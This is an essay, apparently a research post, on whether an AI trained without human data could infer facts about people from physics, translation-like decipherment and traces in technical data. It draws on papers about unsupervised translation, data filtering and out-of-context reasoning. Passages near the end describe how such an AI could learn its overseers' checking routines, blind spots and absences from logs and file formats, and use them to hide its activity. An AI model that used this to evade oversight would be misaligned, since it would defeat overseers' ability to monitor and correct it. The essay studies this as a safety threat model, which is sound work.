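The theory also needs a prior for English texts, based on how plausible each is as a translation. A language model could supply it. GPT-3, for instance, gives the sentence "The calf nursed from its mother" more than 1,000 times the probability of the same sentence with "father". The method applies every translator to all the recorded texts and keeps the one whose translations are most probable overall.

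A translator that swapped "mother" and "father" would soon produce many improbable sentences. One that turned "reef" into "ocean basin" would have sea turtles gathering in the deep ocean, where they don't live. Changing "turtles" as well could hide that mistake, but it would make other sentences about turtles odd. The translator needs no knowledge of calves or turtles, because the prior contains it.

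The prior must allow for everything the speakers say, but it doesn't otherwise have to match what they talk about. If it treated one of their real topics as impossible, the correct translator would rank below a wrong one. Allowing for extra topics does little harm, such as including smartphones in a prior used to translate whales.

### Three Welsh sentences

To see how much the two sides must have in common, Goldwasser and colleagues reduce a language to facts about pairs of things. Each thing is a point in a diagram, and each fact is an arrow from one point to another, such as an arrow from "sharks" to "salmon" if sharks eat salmon. They call the diagram a knowledge graph. Their example has four English sentences:

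- sharks eat salmon
- salmon eat herring
- sharks eat sharks
- herring eat mysidacea (small animals like shrimps)

A reader who knows no Welsh also has three Welsh sentences, which express three of these facts:

- bwytaodd siarc siarc
- bwytaodd eog bennog
- bwytaodd siarc eog

*Bwytaodd* is in every Welsh sentence and "eat" is in every English one, so they probably correspond. That leaves 24 ways to match the three Welsh animals with the four English ones. *Siarc* occurs twice in one sentence, and only sharks eat their own kind, so *siarc* means "shark". The other sentence with *siarc* also contains *eog*, and the only other animal that sharks eat is salmon, so *eog* means "salmon". Salmon eat herring, so *bennog* means "herring". The reader also learns that Welsh puts the verb first.

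Now suppose nobody had mentioned sharks eating sharks. The Welsh sentences would form a chain of three animals, *siarc*, *eog* and *bennog*, each eating the next, while the English sentences would form a chain of four. *Siarc* could then be the shark or the salmon, and the reader could not tell which even after reading the same two Welsh facts a million times. Another fact about the animals would help more than repetition.

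### The error bound

Goldwasser and colleagues prove a general version of this for randomly generated graphs. With at least 99% probability, the error is at most of the order of

log n / (α²d) + (1/α) × √(r log n / m)

The error is the share of source sentences that the chosen translator gets wrong. The other symbols are:

- **n**, the number of things in the English graph
- **r**, the number of things in the source graph, which are an unknown selection from the n
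- **d**, the average number of facts about each thing, a rough measure of how rich the language is
- **α**, the common ground, meaning how far the two graphs agree on the facts, from 0 (no more than chance) to 1 (complete agreement)
- **m**, the number of source sentences that the solver has

The second term shrinks as the solver collects more sentences, and a hundred times as many would cut it to a tenth. The first term does not contain m, so no amount of text reduces it. That term covers ambiguities like the one in the shortened Welsh example.

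Halving the common ground quadruples the first term, because α is squared. A language with four times as many facts about each thing would bring it back down. The table shows this for n = 10,000, leaving out the theorem's constant factor:

| Common ground α | Facts per thing d | First term |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 500 | 0.11 |
| 0.25 | 500 | 0.43 |
| 0.25 | 2,000 | 0.11 |

The theorem's exact form replaces d with the number of possible source things multiplied by the chance that a fact links any two of them. The source language itself therefore has to be rich. This could be part of the difficulty with Etruscan and Linear A, whose surviving texts are mostly epitaphs and lists.

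The bound's constants are too large for it to be a practical estimate. Goldwasser and colleagues ran simulations with 9 things in the source graph and 10 in the English one. For graphs of that size with complete agreement, the bound on the error rate is about 171, even though an error rate cannot exceed 1. If α is one half and a tenth of all pairs are linked, the bound guarantees less than 10% error only for languages with at least about 400,000 things. The simulated translators still became more accurate as the source graph grew. So the theorem is more useful for showing how the quantities trade off than for calculating how much whales and people must have in common.

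#### Common nonsense

Their other model assumes nothing about grammar. Some statements, such as a claim to have died three times tomorrow, make no sense in any language because of the laws of nature. The correct translator never turns a real message into such nonsense, but a wrong one eventually will.

Suppose that a tenth of all possible texts are nonsense and that a completely wrong translator picks texts more or less at random. It then has a 0.9 chance of avoiding nonsense on each message. If a translator takes a million bits to describe, there are 2^1,000,000 candidates, and about 6.6 million different messages would reduce the expected number of wrong translators that never produce nonsense to less than one. The calculation works like the one for Netflix records.

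Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that translating without a bilingual text might not take much more data than learning from one. They also prove that, for some sets of translators, no method could do much better than theirs. In this model the shared background could consist entirely of facts about the physical world, since the solver only has to know what cannot happen.

Both models, like Shannon's, measure only information, so finding the best translator might still take an impractical amount of computing. Goldwasser and colleagues say that neither model is meant to describe real languages accurately. They also say that success could be hard to recognise, because two beings might talk through a faulty translator and both find the conversation perfectly natural.

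### Tests on artificial languages

Programs that translate between human languages without bilingual texts often use back-translation. They translate a sentence into the other language and back, then adjust themselves to recover the original more accurately. Guerin, Steinert-Threlkeld and Chemla (2024), in *The Impact of Syntactic and Semantic Proximity on Machine Translation with Back-Translation*, used artificial languages to find out why this works.

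Similar word frequencies, some shared vocabulary and similar grammar were not enough to explain why translation succeeded. Translation improved when words in both languages fell into similar groups by topic, even though these groups were only a crude clue to meaning. Guerin and colleagues suspect that translation works between real languages because they have richer connections between meanings, which are parallel in both. Their results fit the idea that translation requires speakers of both languages to talk about similar things in similar ways, which is close to what α measures.

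In *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication*, Levy, Paradise and colleagues (2025) tried to translate languages that AI programs had developed for themselves. In each game, one program saw a photograph and sent a message of six symbols from an alphabet of 64. Another program had to use the message to pick the same photograph out of ten. Both were rewarded only when the second program chose correctly, so they had to invent a code. In the versions whose messages translated best, the second program chose correctly 78% of the time, against 10% by chance.

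The researchers then trained a translation system on the messages and on English captions of photographs from the same collection, without telling it which caption belonged to which message. They scored the translations with BLEU, which measures from 0 to 100 how many words and phrases a translation shares with a reference. Translations of messages from the best game scored 9.2, while those of messages from programs that had never learned to play scored 0.07.

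A score of 9.2 is low for ordinary translation, but the same system scored only 5.7 on Chinese captions, for which it had less text. The translations usually named the main object in the photograph and sometimes added things that weren't there, such as a mouse. Some of the score may come from phrases that many captions share. Comparing the translations with captions of the wrong photographs would have been a stricter test.

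The two sides also had far more in common than whales and people do. The captions described photographs from the collection used in the games, and both programs recognised images with a network already trained on human-labelled photographs. The experiment therefore shows that translation can partly work when α is high, but gives little evidence of how low α can go.

Levy and colleagues had expected harder games to produce richer messages that were easier to translate. But the most varied messages, which came from a game in which the photographs showed similar kinds of things, such as a giraffe and a cow, scored lowest, at 6.1. This shows that variety alone is a poor sign that someone could translate a language. It doesn't contradict the theorem, because varied messages need not express more facts about each thing.

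### Learning Chinese from a Chinese dictionary

Philosophers have asked whether a solver could get from symbols to meanings without some prior connection between them. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad imagines someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese. Each definition leads only to more words that the learner doesn't understand.

Harnad considers the task difficult for a learner who already speaks another language and impossible for one who has no first language. He thinks codebreakers and decipherers manage something similar only because they have a first language and experience of the world.

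The Welsh example suggests how an English speaker might begin. Dictionary definitions connect words much as facts about feeding connect fish, and the learner knows a similar set of connections in English. Goldwasser and colleagues' theorem doesn't help a learner without a first language, who has no prior to compare with the dictionary.

Harnad's own solution is to connect some basic words to things the learner can recognise through the senses. The learner can then pick up other words from definitions. Someone who can recognise horses and stripes can learn what a zebra is without having seen one.

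#### The octopus

The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a similar argument about language models in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They imagine two English speakers stranded on separate islands who send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is excellent at finding statistical patterns. After a long time it cuts the cable and replies in place of one of the islanders.

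The octopus manages small talk well enough. Then the remaining islander reports that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon from some sticks. The octopus can't work out an answer because it has never learned what "bear" or "sticks" refers to. Bender and Koller conclude that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning. They accept that a system might learn meaning if its data also connected the language to something outside language.

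Language models can now give sensible advice about bears and sticks, which counts against the practical half of the argument. But these models have learned from an enormous amount of human writing, including many accounts of what people do with sticks, while the octopus has read only two people's messages. Developers have also trained many models on pictures and on human judgements of their answers, so those models' performance is not a test of Bender and Koller's claim about form alone.

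The octopus also has more to start from than Harnad's learner without a first language. It lives under the same gravity as the islanders, experiences the tides and has to avoid predators. If the islanders often discussed fish and tides, this small common ground might let it match some of their words with things it knew.

#### Interpreting a speaker from scratch

The philosopher W. V. Quine imagined a translator who, unlike the octopus, can watch the speaker. In *Word and Object* (1960), a linguist hears someone say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The word might mean "rabbit", "undetached rabbit parts" or "a brief stage in a rabbit's life". Pointing doesn't help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at its parts. The linguist could ask whether this is the same gavagai as that one, but would first have to translate "the same", and could do so in a way that fitted either answer.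 Quine argued that rival translations could fit everything the speaker would ever say, and that no further fact would make one of them right.

In *Radical Interpretation* (1973), Donald Davidson, another American philosopher, described how an interpreter might proceed anyway. If a German speaker tends to agree with "Es regnet" when it is raining nearby, the sentence may mean that it is raining. But what people say depends on both their beliefs and the meanings of their words, and the interpreter knows neither. Davidson's solution is to assume that the speaker is mostly right by the interpreter's own standards. In terms of the theorem, this means assuming a large α before starting.

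Quine's alternatives matter less in practice than his example suggests. A translator who thought "gavagai" meant undetached rabbit parts would look for food in the same places as one who thought it meant "rabbit". The ambiguity between shark and salmon in the shortened Welsh example is more serious, because a reader who chose wrongly would be wrong about which animal to avoid. More facts can settle this kind of ambiguity.

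### Matching separately trained models

A more recent reply to Harnad comes from AI models that represent each picture or piece of text as a list of numbers, called an embedding. Embeddings of similar things are usually close together, like neighbouring points on a map. If a model trained only on pictures puts cats near dogs and far from aeroplanes, and one trained only on text does the same with the words, a program might match pictures with words by comparing the distances, without any examples of pictures paired with their names.

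Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, tried to match pictures and words without any paired examples, using a range of models and four datasets. In many cases they succeeded. They also built a program that used such a match to classify pictures more accurately than chance. However, they had developed a way to choose sets of categories for which a match was especially likely, so the successes may not be typical.

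Models trained on similar kinds of data are easier to compare. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025) describes a method that converts one text model's embeddings into another's without paired data or access to the first model. Someone who obtained unfamiliar embeddings could convert them this way and then use existing tools to recover information about the original text.

The distances in a picture model and a text model are not always on the same scale, so *RankAlign* (2026) compares only their order, for example whether cats are closer to dogs than to horses. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) reports that language and vision models agree approximately up to a rotation. A rotation moves the points but keeps the distances between them the same, so it doesn't prevent us from comparing the models.

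These results support the view that the structure of a large body of data can narrow down what its parts refer to. They are weaker evidence about what a solver from a different world could infer. People took the pictures and wrote the text, and they tend to photograph and write about the same things, so the two models share much of their background even without paired examples.

The examples use the four kinds of background knowledge as follows:

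| Case | Physical knowledge | General knowledge of people | Knowledge of the setting | Records on the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitution cipher | Statistics | People send meaningful messages | English | None |
| Welsh sentences | Counting and comparison | Speakers mostly state facts | None about Welsh | Which of these animals eat which |
| Programs' messages | Statistics | What people mention in captions | English | Captions from the same photograph collection |
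| Chinese dictionary, second language | Experience of objects | People define words by simpler ones | None about Chinese | None |
| Octopus | Experience of the sea | None | None | The islanders' past messages |
| Pictures and words | Comparing distances | What people photograph and write about | The languages in the training text | None |

### The unreadable encyclopaedia

A thought experiment from writing on AI safety shows how little extra information a reader can need to make sense of a large text. A detailed encyclopaedia of the world is written entirely in Linear A, which nobody can read, so it is almost useless. Then someone finds a short text in both Linear A and English, long enough to work out the language. The whole encyclopaedia becomes readable, although the short text contains hardly any of its facts.

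By a rough calculation, a word list that makes the encyclopaedia readable contains about a thousandth as much information as the encyclopaedia itself. Suppose the encyclopaedia uses 20,000 different words, each with one English equivalent. Matching them all takes about 20,000 × log₂(20,000), or roughly 290,000 bits. If the encyclopaedia has 40 million words averaging five letters, and each letter carries 1.5 bits as in English, it holds about 300 million bits.

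A real key would also need grammar and idioms, and the reader would have to use it competently. In *RASHID*, GPT-5.1 sometimes failed to do this with the dictionary meanings.

A short key works only because the encyclopaedia's writers and readers live in the same world. A long enough key could also turn a book of random symbols of the same length into an English encyclopaedia, but that key would have to contain nearly all the facts.

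Readers might also be able to work out the language without the bilingual text. The Welsh sentences came with no translations, but a reader who knew what fish eat could still work out what the words meant. In principle, someone who already knew many of the facts in the encyclopaedia could do the same on a larger scale and then read the entries on everything else.

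## Could knowledge of people be worked out from physics and a few observations?

A reader can sometimes work out an unknown language from facts they share with its writers, but an AI that had learned only physics would first need some facts about people. It could get these without human data if the laws of nature and a few observations were enough to work out what people are like. The best-known dispute about how much can be learned from a few observations concerns physics.

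### Three frames of a falling apple

In *That Alien Message*, Yudkowsky wrote that a superintelligence watching through a webcam would have thought of Einstein's general relativity by the third frame of a falling apple. He added that this theory, in which gravity comes from the curvature of space and time, would be "perhaps not the dominant hypothesis" compared with Newton's, in which masses attract each other.

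Showing acceleration takes at least three frames. If a webcam films a falling apple at 30 frames a second and the first frame catches the moment of release, the apple falls about 5 mm before the second frame and another 16 mm before the third. These distances show that the apple is speeding up, but a fourth frame is needed to show whether it is doing so at a steady rate.

A computational physicist who writes as titotal replied in 2023 with *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* titotal accepts that the first few frames would be very informative. If the apple turns slightly, marks near its centre move further than marks near its edge, and some vanish on one side while others appear on the opposite side, which suggests a solid object in three dimensions. But successive frames are closely correlated, so once 20 frames have shown a steady acceleration, the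 21st adds very little.

The frames also contain no usable trace of the attraction between masses. For two apples of 0.1 kg, half a metre apart, Newton's law gives

force = 6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ × 0.1 × 0.1 ÷ 0.5² ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons

titotal rounds this to 2 × 10⁻¹² and puts the force of a gentle breeze on an apple at 0.02 newtons, billions of times as much. With no other forces acting, each apple would move about a nanometre in ten seconds. (The post makes the distance about ten times smaller because of an arithmetical slip, but a webcam could not detect either.) More footage might not help, because two apples side by side can change the flow of air in a way that pushes them together. Henry Cavendish did measure the attraction between objects in a laboratory in 1798, but he needed very heavy balls, a delicate balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts.

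Simpler theories than Newton's fit the frames equally well. Two apples that fall side by side move downwards and not towards each other, which looks like evidence against Newton. To keep his theory, the superintelligence would have to suppose that an unseen body more than 10²⁵ times as heavy as an apple lay below the picture. It could more simply suppose that everything accelerates downwards, or that the camera is on an accelerating spaceship.

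It also could not tell how gravity depends on distance, since gravity strengthens by less than one part in a million over a fall of 2 m. The evidence that favoured Einstein over Newton was even subtler. Mercury's orbit, for example, turns about a hundredth of a degree per century more than Newton's theory predicts.

### Is relativity the simpler theory?

One commenter replied that the frames cannot favour Newton over Einstein either, because both theories predict the same fall. The ranking therefore depends on the prior, and a prior that favours simplicity depends on how many bits it takes to state each theory.

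Einstein's equations fit on one line for a reader who knows the mathematics of curved spaces. Newton's theory may look simpler only because people take flat space for granted. Einstein's equations are much harder to solve on a computer, but that doesn't make the theory longer to state.

titotal granted that relativity was the simplest choice for someone who knew what Einstein knew, including Maxwell's equations of electricity and magnetism. Three frames of an apple do not supply that knowledge. Some commenters hoped to get it from the light in the picture, for example from the way a lens bends different colours. But a webcam reduces the light at each point to three numbers, which is too few to reconstruct its spectrum.

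Another commenter argued that Newton's laws alone could not produce apples, which depend on chemistry, so a reasoner should prefer laws that allow chemistry. titotal answered that the apple and grass pictured in the post were computer graphics, and that the programs that drew them contained neither theory of gravity.

Yudkowsky's defenders can also point out that he only claimed relativity would be a hypothesis under consideration. That is much easier to believe, but it means that seeing the apple contributes almost nothing, because a superintelligence that had explored enough geometry could have listed relativity beforehand. Listing the right theory would still be useful, because a later observation could pick it out. Until then, the superintelligence would have no reason to act on it.

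### Searching for a theory

Even if the frames contained enough information, the superintelligence would still have to find the theory that fits them. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, an essay by a pseudonymous computer scientist, compares this with finding the shortest route through a list of cities. A map contains the information needed, but trying every route through a few dozen cities would take longer than the age of the universe.

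A critic in the same debate estimated how far a blind search through computer programs could get towards finding a ray tracer, which draws a three-dimensional scene by following rays of light. A very compact ray tracer apparently takes 64 bytes, or 512 bits, and there are about 10¹⁵⁴ programs of that length. If every atom in the universe tested one program per nanosecond for 100 billion years, together they would test about 3 × 10¹⁰⁷, enough to cover programs of up to about 44 bytes. With only the atoms of the Milky Way, 100 years and a more realistic time for each test, the limit falls to about 30 bytes. The program would also need a description of the scene, which could be longer than the ray tracer.

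Opponents answer that nobody would search blindly. A patient mathematician could list a million natural ideas about what a grid of numbers might represent, probably including a view of a three-dimensional space. The mathematician could then adjust a sphere or a light source a little at a time and keep each change that improved the fit, much as codebreakers test part of a key at a time.

The critic replied that people invented ray tracers after they had learned physics from far more evidence than one picture. Someone who calls the idea natural may be relying on that earlier learning. A step-by-step search also works only if a partly correct theory fits better than a wrong one. In *Challenge*, participants saw no such sign of progress on the unsolved file.

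### What AI systems learn from watching things move

Researchers have tested whether AI systems learn laws of motion when they have much more data than three frames. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on simulated planetary orbits. It predicted the planets' positions accurately, even in solar systems it had not seen. The researchers then trained it on a small set of examples to predict the force on a planet. A network that had learned Newton's law should have learned to do this easily, but the forces it predicted implied a nonsensical law of gravity, which changed with the test data.

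A few general assumptions can make a large difference to what a network learns. The earlier network had received each coordinate as one of 7,000 labels, with nothing to show that neighbouring labels meant neighbouring places. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) gave a network the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added small errors during training so that it would learn to tolerate its own errors. It then fitted ellipses to the orbits, as Kepler had done. When they also limited it to the most recent positions, it could no longer rely on the shape of the whole orbit, and it developed an internal representation of Newton's forces.

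None of these assumptions is about gravity, which supports the view that a good reasoner can start with very little. But the researchers knew which law they wanted the network to find. Orbits are also far more informative than a falling apple. On the most elongated simulated orbits, a planet's greatest distance from the sun is nine times its smallest, so the force varies by a factor of 81.

Video is less informative because it has no built-in scale of length or time. *Objects in Generated Videos Are Slower Than They Appear* (2025) describes a test that avoids this problem by comparing two objects falling at the same time. Most of the video generators tested violated Galileo's principle that all objects fall at the same rate. The larger versions of two models produced slower motion than the smaller ones.

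*Foresight at the Event Boundary* (2026) reports that the gravity implied by generated videos averaged 3.36 m/s² for one model and 8.09 for the model closest to Earth's 9.8. Even the closest model's results varied so widely, with a standard deviation of 11.94, that its average is a poor guide to any single video. *PISA Experiments* (2025) describes a generator trained on falling objects. After testing it on heights and distances outside its training range, the researchers concluded that it might struggle to learn a fully general law.

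Developers build these generators to make convincing videos, so the failures do not rule out that a better reasoner could find the law in the same footage. But a system can evidently learn to imitate motion without learning the law behind it.

### What follows from general principles

AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned to play chess better than any person by playing against itself. A commenter on *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* cites it as an example of fast and general learning from only a game's rules. Good play follows from the rules, so enough calculation can find it. But no amount of calculation would reveal that a knight moves in an L shape, because the people who developed chess could have given it a different move.

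Knowledge of people is a similar mixture. Some of it might follow from principles that apply to any intelligent species:

- **Goals.** Creatures that evolved by natural selection will usually act as if they want to survive and obtain resources, because those that didn't would have left fewer descendants.
- **Cooperation.** Suppose a favour costs the giver 1 unit and is worth 3 to the receiver, and each of two partners stops helping for good if the other ever refuses. Helping then pays if the chance of another exchange is greater than 1/3, the cost divided by the benefit. A reasoner could work this out without having seen any creature do a favour.
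- **Efficient codes.** A good code gives common messages short signals. If four messages occur 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 of the time, the signals 0, 10, 110 and 111 take 1.75 bits on average, while signals of equal length take 2. So a reasoner could guess that common words tend to be short.

These principles describe tendencies and leave out most of the details, such as what people count as a favour, whom they trust and which short word they use most.

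### Would evolution produce people again?

The scientists in Yudkowsky's story work out that the aliens probably evolved asexually, with occasional exchanges of genes and brain content. Whether such reasoning could succeed depends partly on how predictable evolution is.

In *Wonderful Life* (1989), the American palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued that if the history of life could be rerun, humans would almost certainly not appear. He relied on fossils from the Burgess Shale in Canada, which preserve many strange animals from about 500 million years ago. Gould saw no sign that the groups that survived had been better designed than those that died out.

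Simon Conway Morris, a British palaeontologist who had studied the same fossils, reached the opposite conclusion. In *Life's Solution* (2003), he argued that something like humans was almost inevitable because unrelated species so often evolve similar solutions. Octopuses and vertebrates, for instance, independently evolved eyes with a lens that focuses light on a retina.

An experiment with bacteria gives each side some support. In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski started 12 populations from nearly identical *E. coli*. All 12 evolved to grow faster in their new conditions, as Conway Morris might have expected. But only one evolved the ability to feed on citrate in the presence of oxygen, and it took more than 30,000 generations. When his team restarted that population from frozen samples, the ability reappeared only in samples from about generation 20,000 or later, apparently because earlier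 chance mutations had made it possible. However, bacteria in a flask are a limited guide to how minds evolve.

Even if Conway Morris is right that evolution tends to reach similar solutions, those solutions can differ in important ways. In the human eye, nerve fibres run in front of the retina and leave through a gap in it, which creates a blind spot. An octopus's nerve fibres run behind its retina, so it has no blind spot. A physicist could predict that many animals would have lenses, but would have to examine people to learn that they have a blind spot.

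### Words, calendars and other accidents

Human culture has even more details that could have been different. The same animal is a *dog* in English, a *Hund* in German, a *chien* in French and an *inu* in Japanese, and nothing about the animal favours one of these sounds. The Swiss linguist Ferdinand de Saussure made this arbitrariness a basic principle of the study of language. Exceptions such as *cuckoo*, which imitates the bird's call, make up only a small part of any vocabulary.

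Calendars depend on both astronomy and human convention. A reasoner could work out from astronomy that a year lasts about 365.2422 days, so a calendar that keeps pace with the seasons needs about 97 leap days every 400 years. Astronomy would not be enough to work out that the leap day goes in February or that a week has seven days. The reasoner also couldn't assume that every calendar follows the seasons, because the Islamic calendar has 12 lunar months and a year of about 354 days.

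Some features of technology are also accidents of history. A commenter on *Challenge* points out that binary computers that group bits in eights are now standard, but engineers have also built decimal computers and others that handled 36 bits at a time.

The four kinds of knowledge divide as follows:

| Kind of knowledge | What general principles might give | What someone has to observe |
|---|---|---|
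| Physical knowledge | Which laws are mathematically possible | Which laws hold; the strength of gravity |
| General knowledge of people | They pursue goals and exchange favours | The blind spot; what frightens or reassures them |
| Knowledge of the setting | Common words tend to be short | The words; the seven-day week |
| Records on the target | Nothing specific | A person's name, habits and history |

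### How much would have to be observed?

The human genome gives a rough idea of how large the unpredictable part could be. It has about 3.1 billion letters from an alphabet of four, so each letter takes 2 bits:

3.1 billion × 2 ≈ 6.2 billion bits

That is about 0.8 gigabytes, which agrees with a comment on *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* that human DNA holds less than one gigabyte. This figure is an upper bound for one genome, because many sequences repeat and many letters could change with little or no effect. If only a tenth of the letters mattered, the total would be about 600 million bits. Natural selection makes some of those bits predictable, though Gould and Conway Morris would disagree about how many. The genome also doesn't include the cell that reads it or anything a person learns after birth.

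Language adds less information, but still a lot. At 4.7 bits per letter, spelling 20,000 five-letter words takes at most 470,000 bits. A page of 3,000 letters could supply at most about 14,000 of those bits, or 3%, even to a perfect reader.

More intelligence cannot replace these observations. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* gives the example of someone who says that the first of their three siblings is male and the second is female. No reasoner, however clever, could deduce the sex of the third from that.

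The same is true of Yudkowsky's ideal reasoner. People would call a dog *dog* in only some of the worlds that fit its data. If a million worlds fit the data equally well, the reasoner would need about 20 more bits to identify the right one.

Those bits could come from just a few observations. A single file containing a genome would supply billions, and a library would supply most of a language. But a few frames of an apple contain almost none of the relevant bits.

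An AI might also need only a small part of this knowledge to do harm. To hide its activity from overseers, it would need to know when they check its work and what they overlook, but not their word for a dog. It could guess from general principles that overseers have limited time and cannot check everything. With ten yes-or-no observations of their reactions, it could at best pick out one checking routine from 1,024. But it would first have to think of the right routine, and it would have to make the observations without being caught.

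## Could an AI trained without data on people learn about them from what remains?

An AI could learn something about its overseers without watching them. A developer building a domain-restricted AI could leave out novels, news and psychology textbooks, but the AI would still need tasks and data to work on, and both would carry traces of the choices people made in selecting them.

### Traces of people in technical data

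Kumar and Garrabrant call this the problem of implicit human models, and their transit system illustrates it. Passenger counts from a typical city would rise in the morning and late afternoon on five days out of seven. An AI could learn from them that people live by a seven-day week, which it could not have inferred from astronomy. The specification might also include the width of a seat and how sharply a train can brake before standing passengers fall over.

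Data with no obvious connection to people can be just as informative:

- **Units.** Scientific measurements usually come in decimal numbers, and a day has 24 hours of 60 minutes. An AI could learn that whoever took the measurements counts in tens, though not that they have ten fingers.
- **What people measure.** Air-quality stations record ozone at a few parts per billion but ignore argon, which makes up almost 1% of the air. An AI that knew chemistry could guess that ozone harms whoever built the stations.
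- **Buildings.** Most doors are about 2 m high and most steps rise by less than 20 cm. The users are therefore probably shorter than 2 m and climb a little at a time.
- **File formats.** A compact disc stores 44,100 sound samples a second, enough to record frequencies up to half that number, or 22,050 Hz. Listeners presumably hear little above that. JPEG pictures usually store colour in less detail than brightness, because people are less likely to notice the loss.
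- **Logs.** If the handwritten entries in a laboratory's records stop every evening, the staff have probably gone home.

File formats and logs are the most worrying of the remaining data, because an AI could learn from them what its overseers fail to notice and when they are away.

Tests and puzzles also contain information about the people who set them. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) examined a multiple-choice biology test with four answers to each question. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, against 25% for guessing, presumably because the question writers had taken more care to make the correct answer precise. A program could learn this pattern without knowing any biology or what a question writer is.

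Most of these traces are ambiguous. The doors might have been built for machines of that height, and a nightly power cut might explain the gap in the records. But an AI can sometimes use a pattern without being able to explain it. An AI that wanted to avoid being noticed would need to know only that nobody responds at night, and wouldn't need the concept of sleep.

### Piecing together scattered facts

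A developer might try to delete such traces, but the remaining data can still imply a fact after every explicit statement of it is removed. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models could infer such a fact. They trained GPT-3.5 further on distances and compass directions between known cities and five cities whose names they had replaced with numbers. One document gave the distance from City 50337 to Sydney as 16,900 km, but no document identified City 50337 as Paris.

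The researchers used about 5,000 of these facts for each renamed city. They chose only known cities at least 2,000 km away, and added small errors so that the models could not match the distances to figures they had memorised. The models then identified the renamed cities correctly 56% of the time on average, without writing out any reasoning. On multiple-choice questions about local food, where the wrong options were foods from neighbouring countries, they gave the right answer an average probability of 57%.

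Part of this inference needs only geometry. On a globe, one distance places a city on a circle, a second usually narrows it to two points, and a third normally picks one of them. But GPT-3.5's training data had already covered where Sydney was, that Paris existed and what Parisians eat. A model trained without any text about Paris could at best have located City 50337 relative to the other cities. Similarly, someone with a shadow and a clock can work out a place's coordinates, but not that it is called Wisconsin.

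Two of the other tasks depended less on facts about the world. In one, the models saw separate examples of the inputs and outputs of 19 unnamed functions. They could often write the rule, such as x + 14, as a line of code. They also did well with rules such as x + 883, which they are less likely to have seen. In the other task, they saw the results of single coin flips. A solver needs at least 122 flips to tell, with 90% confidence, a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from one that lands heads 80% of the time. In 22 of 24 cases, the researchers could use the probabilities a GPT-3.5 model stated to tell which of these coins it had learned about.

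A model can therefore pick up a weak regularity from many documents, even if none of them states it. In the same way, a domain-restricted AI might learn how often reviewers reject a certain kind of design. But GPT-3.5 already knew what functions and coins are and used that knowledge to describe what it had found, while the restricted AI would lack comparable background.

Treutlein and colleagues thought that models of the time were unlikely to make such inferences where it mattered for safety. Performance was unreliable, and the training documents contained almost nothing except the relevant clues. But those models are now old, and GPT-4 outperformed GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that both attempted.

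### Removing a subject from the training data

To test what happens when a model never learns a subject, O'Brien and colleagues trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) from scratch, after removing text about a hazardous area of biology. Their stricter filter discarded any document containing at least two terms from a list, which removed 8% to 9% of the documents. In the final stage of training, a more lenient version used a second program to keep harmless documents that the list would have removed.

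The filtering worked well. Models trained on the filtered data did no better than chance on the missing subject when they had to rate each possible answer without seeing the others. Their scores on other subjects barely changed.

The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing subject by training them for 10,000 more steps on about 305 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant text. The models still did not catch up with the unfiltered one. When a model has learned a subject and is later trained to suppress it, the knowledge is much easier to restore, usually within a few hundred steps. With one such suppression method, further training on unrelated Wikipedia text was enough to restore it. The same text did not restore the subject in the filtered models because they had no hidden knowledge to recover.

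This is the best evidence that leaving a subject out can have a lasting effect. But 305 million tokens is about 0.06% of the 550 billion the models were originally trained on, and more text might have closed the gap. The models were also small and answered without reasoning at length, so the experiment does not show what a much stronger reasoner could work out about the missing subject from neighbouring ones.

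The filtered models did much better when the researchers supplied the information. They did well on 1,000 questions based on research papers when the prompt included the summary of the relevant paper, so filtering had removed the facts but not the ability to use them. Disrupting a model's internal processing of the subject prevented it from using the summaries, but no defence withstood further training combined with supplied text.

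The filtered models could understand the summaries because they knew English and the rest of biology. A domain-restricted AI that came across a psychology textbook might find it less useful. If the AI had never seen human language, it would first have to decipher the textbook, like someone reading the encyclopaedia in Linear A without a bilingual text.

Filtering out data about people would also be much harder than filtering out one area of biology, which appears in a small share of documents. People wrote nearly all the text on the internet, and most of it concerns them in some way. A developer would probably have to start with simulations and measurements and add text sparingly.

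Replacing real information with false information may not be safe either. O'Brien and colleagues had another AI rewrite the hazardous documents to make them wrong, then trained filtered models on the result, which often raised the models' scores. The researchers suspect that the models learned enough about the subject from the false documents to exploit weaknesses in the test. An AI might similarly learn about passengers from invented city data, because the engineers who invented it would have tried to make it realistic.

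### Models that know nothing after a certain year

Other researchers have trained language models only on text from before a chosen year. Researchers can use these models to test whether a reasoner can reach knowledge that its training data lacked, because historians know what people discovered after that year.

A modern model is no use for such a test because its training data includes the answers. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tested whether one could identify which of two rival theories, such as Einstein's relativity and Hendrik Lorentz's theory of an invisible medium called the aether, reinterpreted earlier results. It was right 87% of the time when the names were shown, but only 48% of the time, no better than guessing, when the researchers disguised them. Even then, it recognised relativity every time because one of the formulas has a distinctive form.

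Telling a modern model to forget what it knows doesn't work well. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) found that models instructed to write like people of an earlier period did not do so convincingly. It describes training on period texts alone as the only method guaranteed to avoid anachronism.

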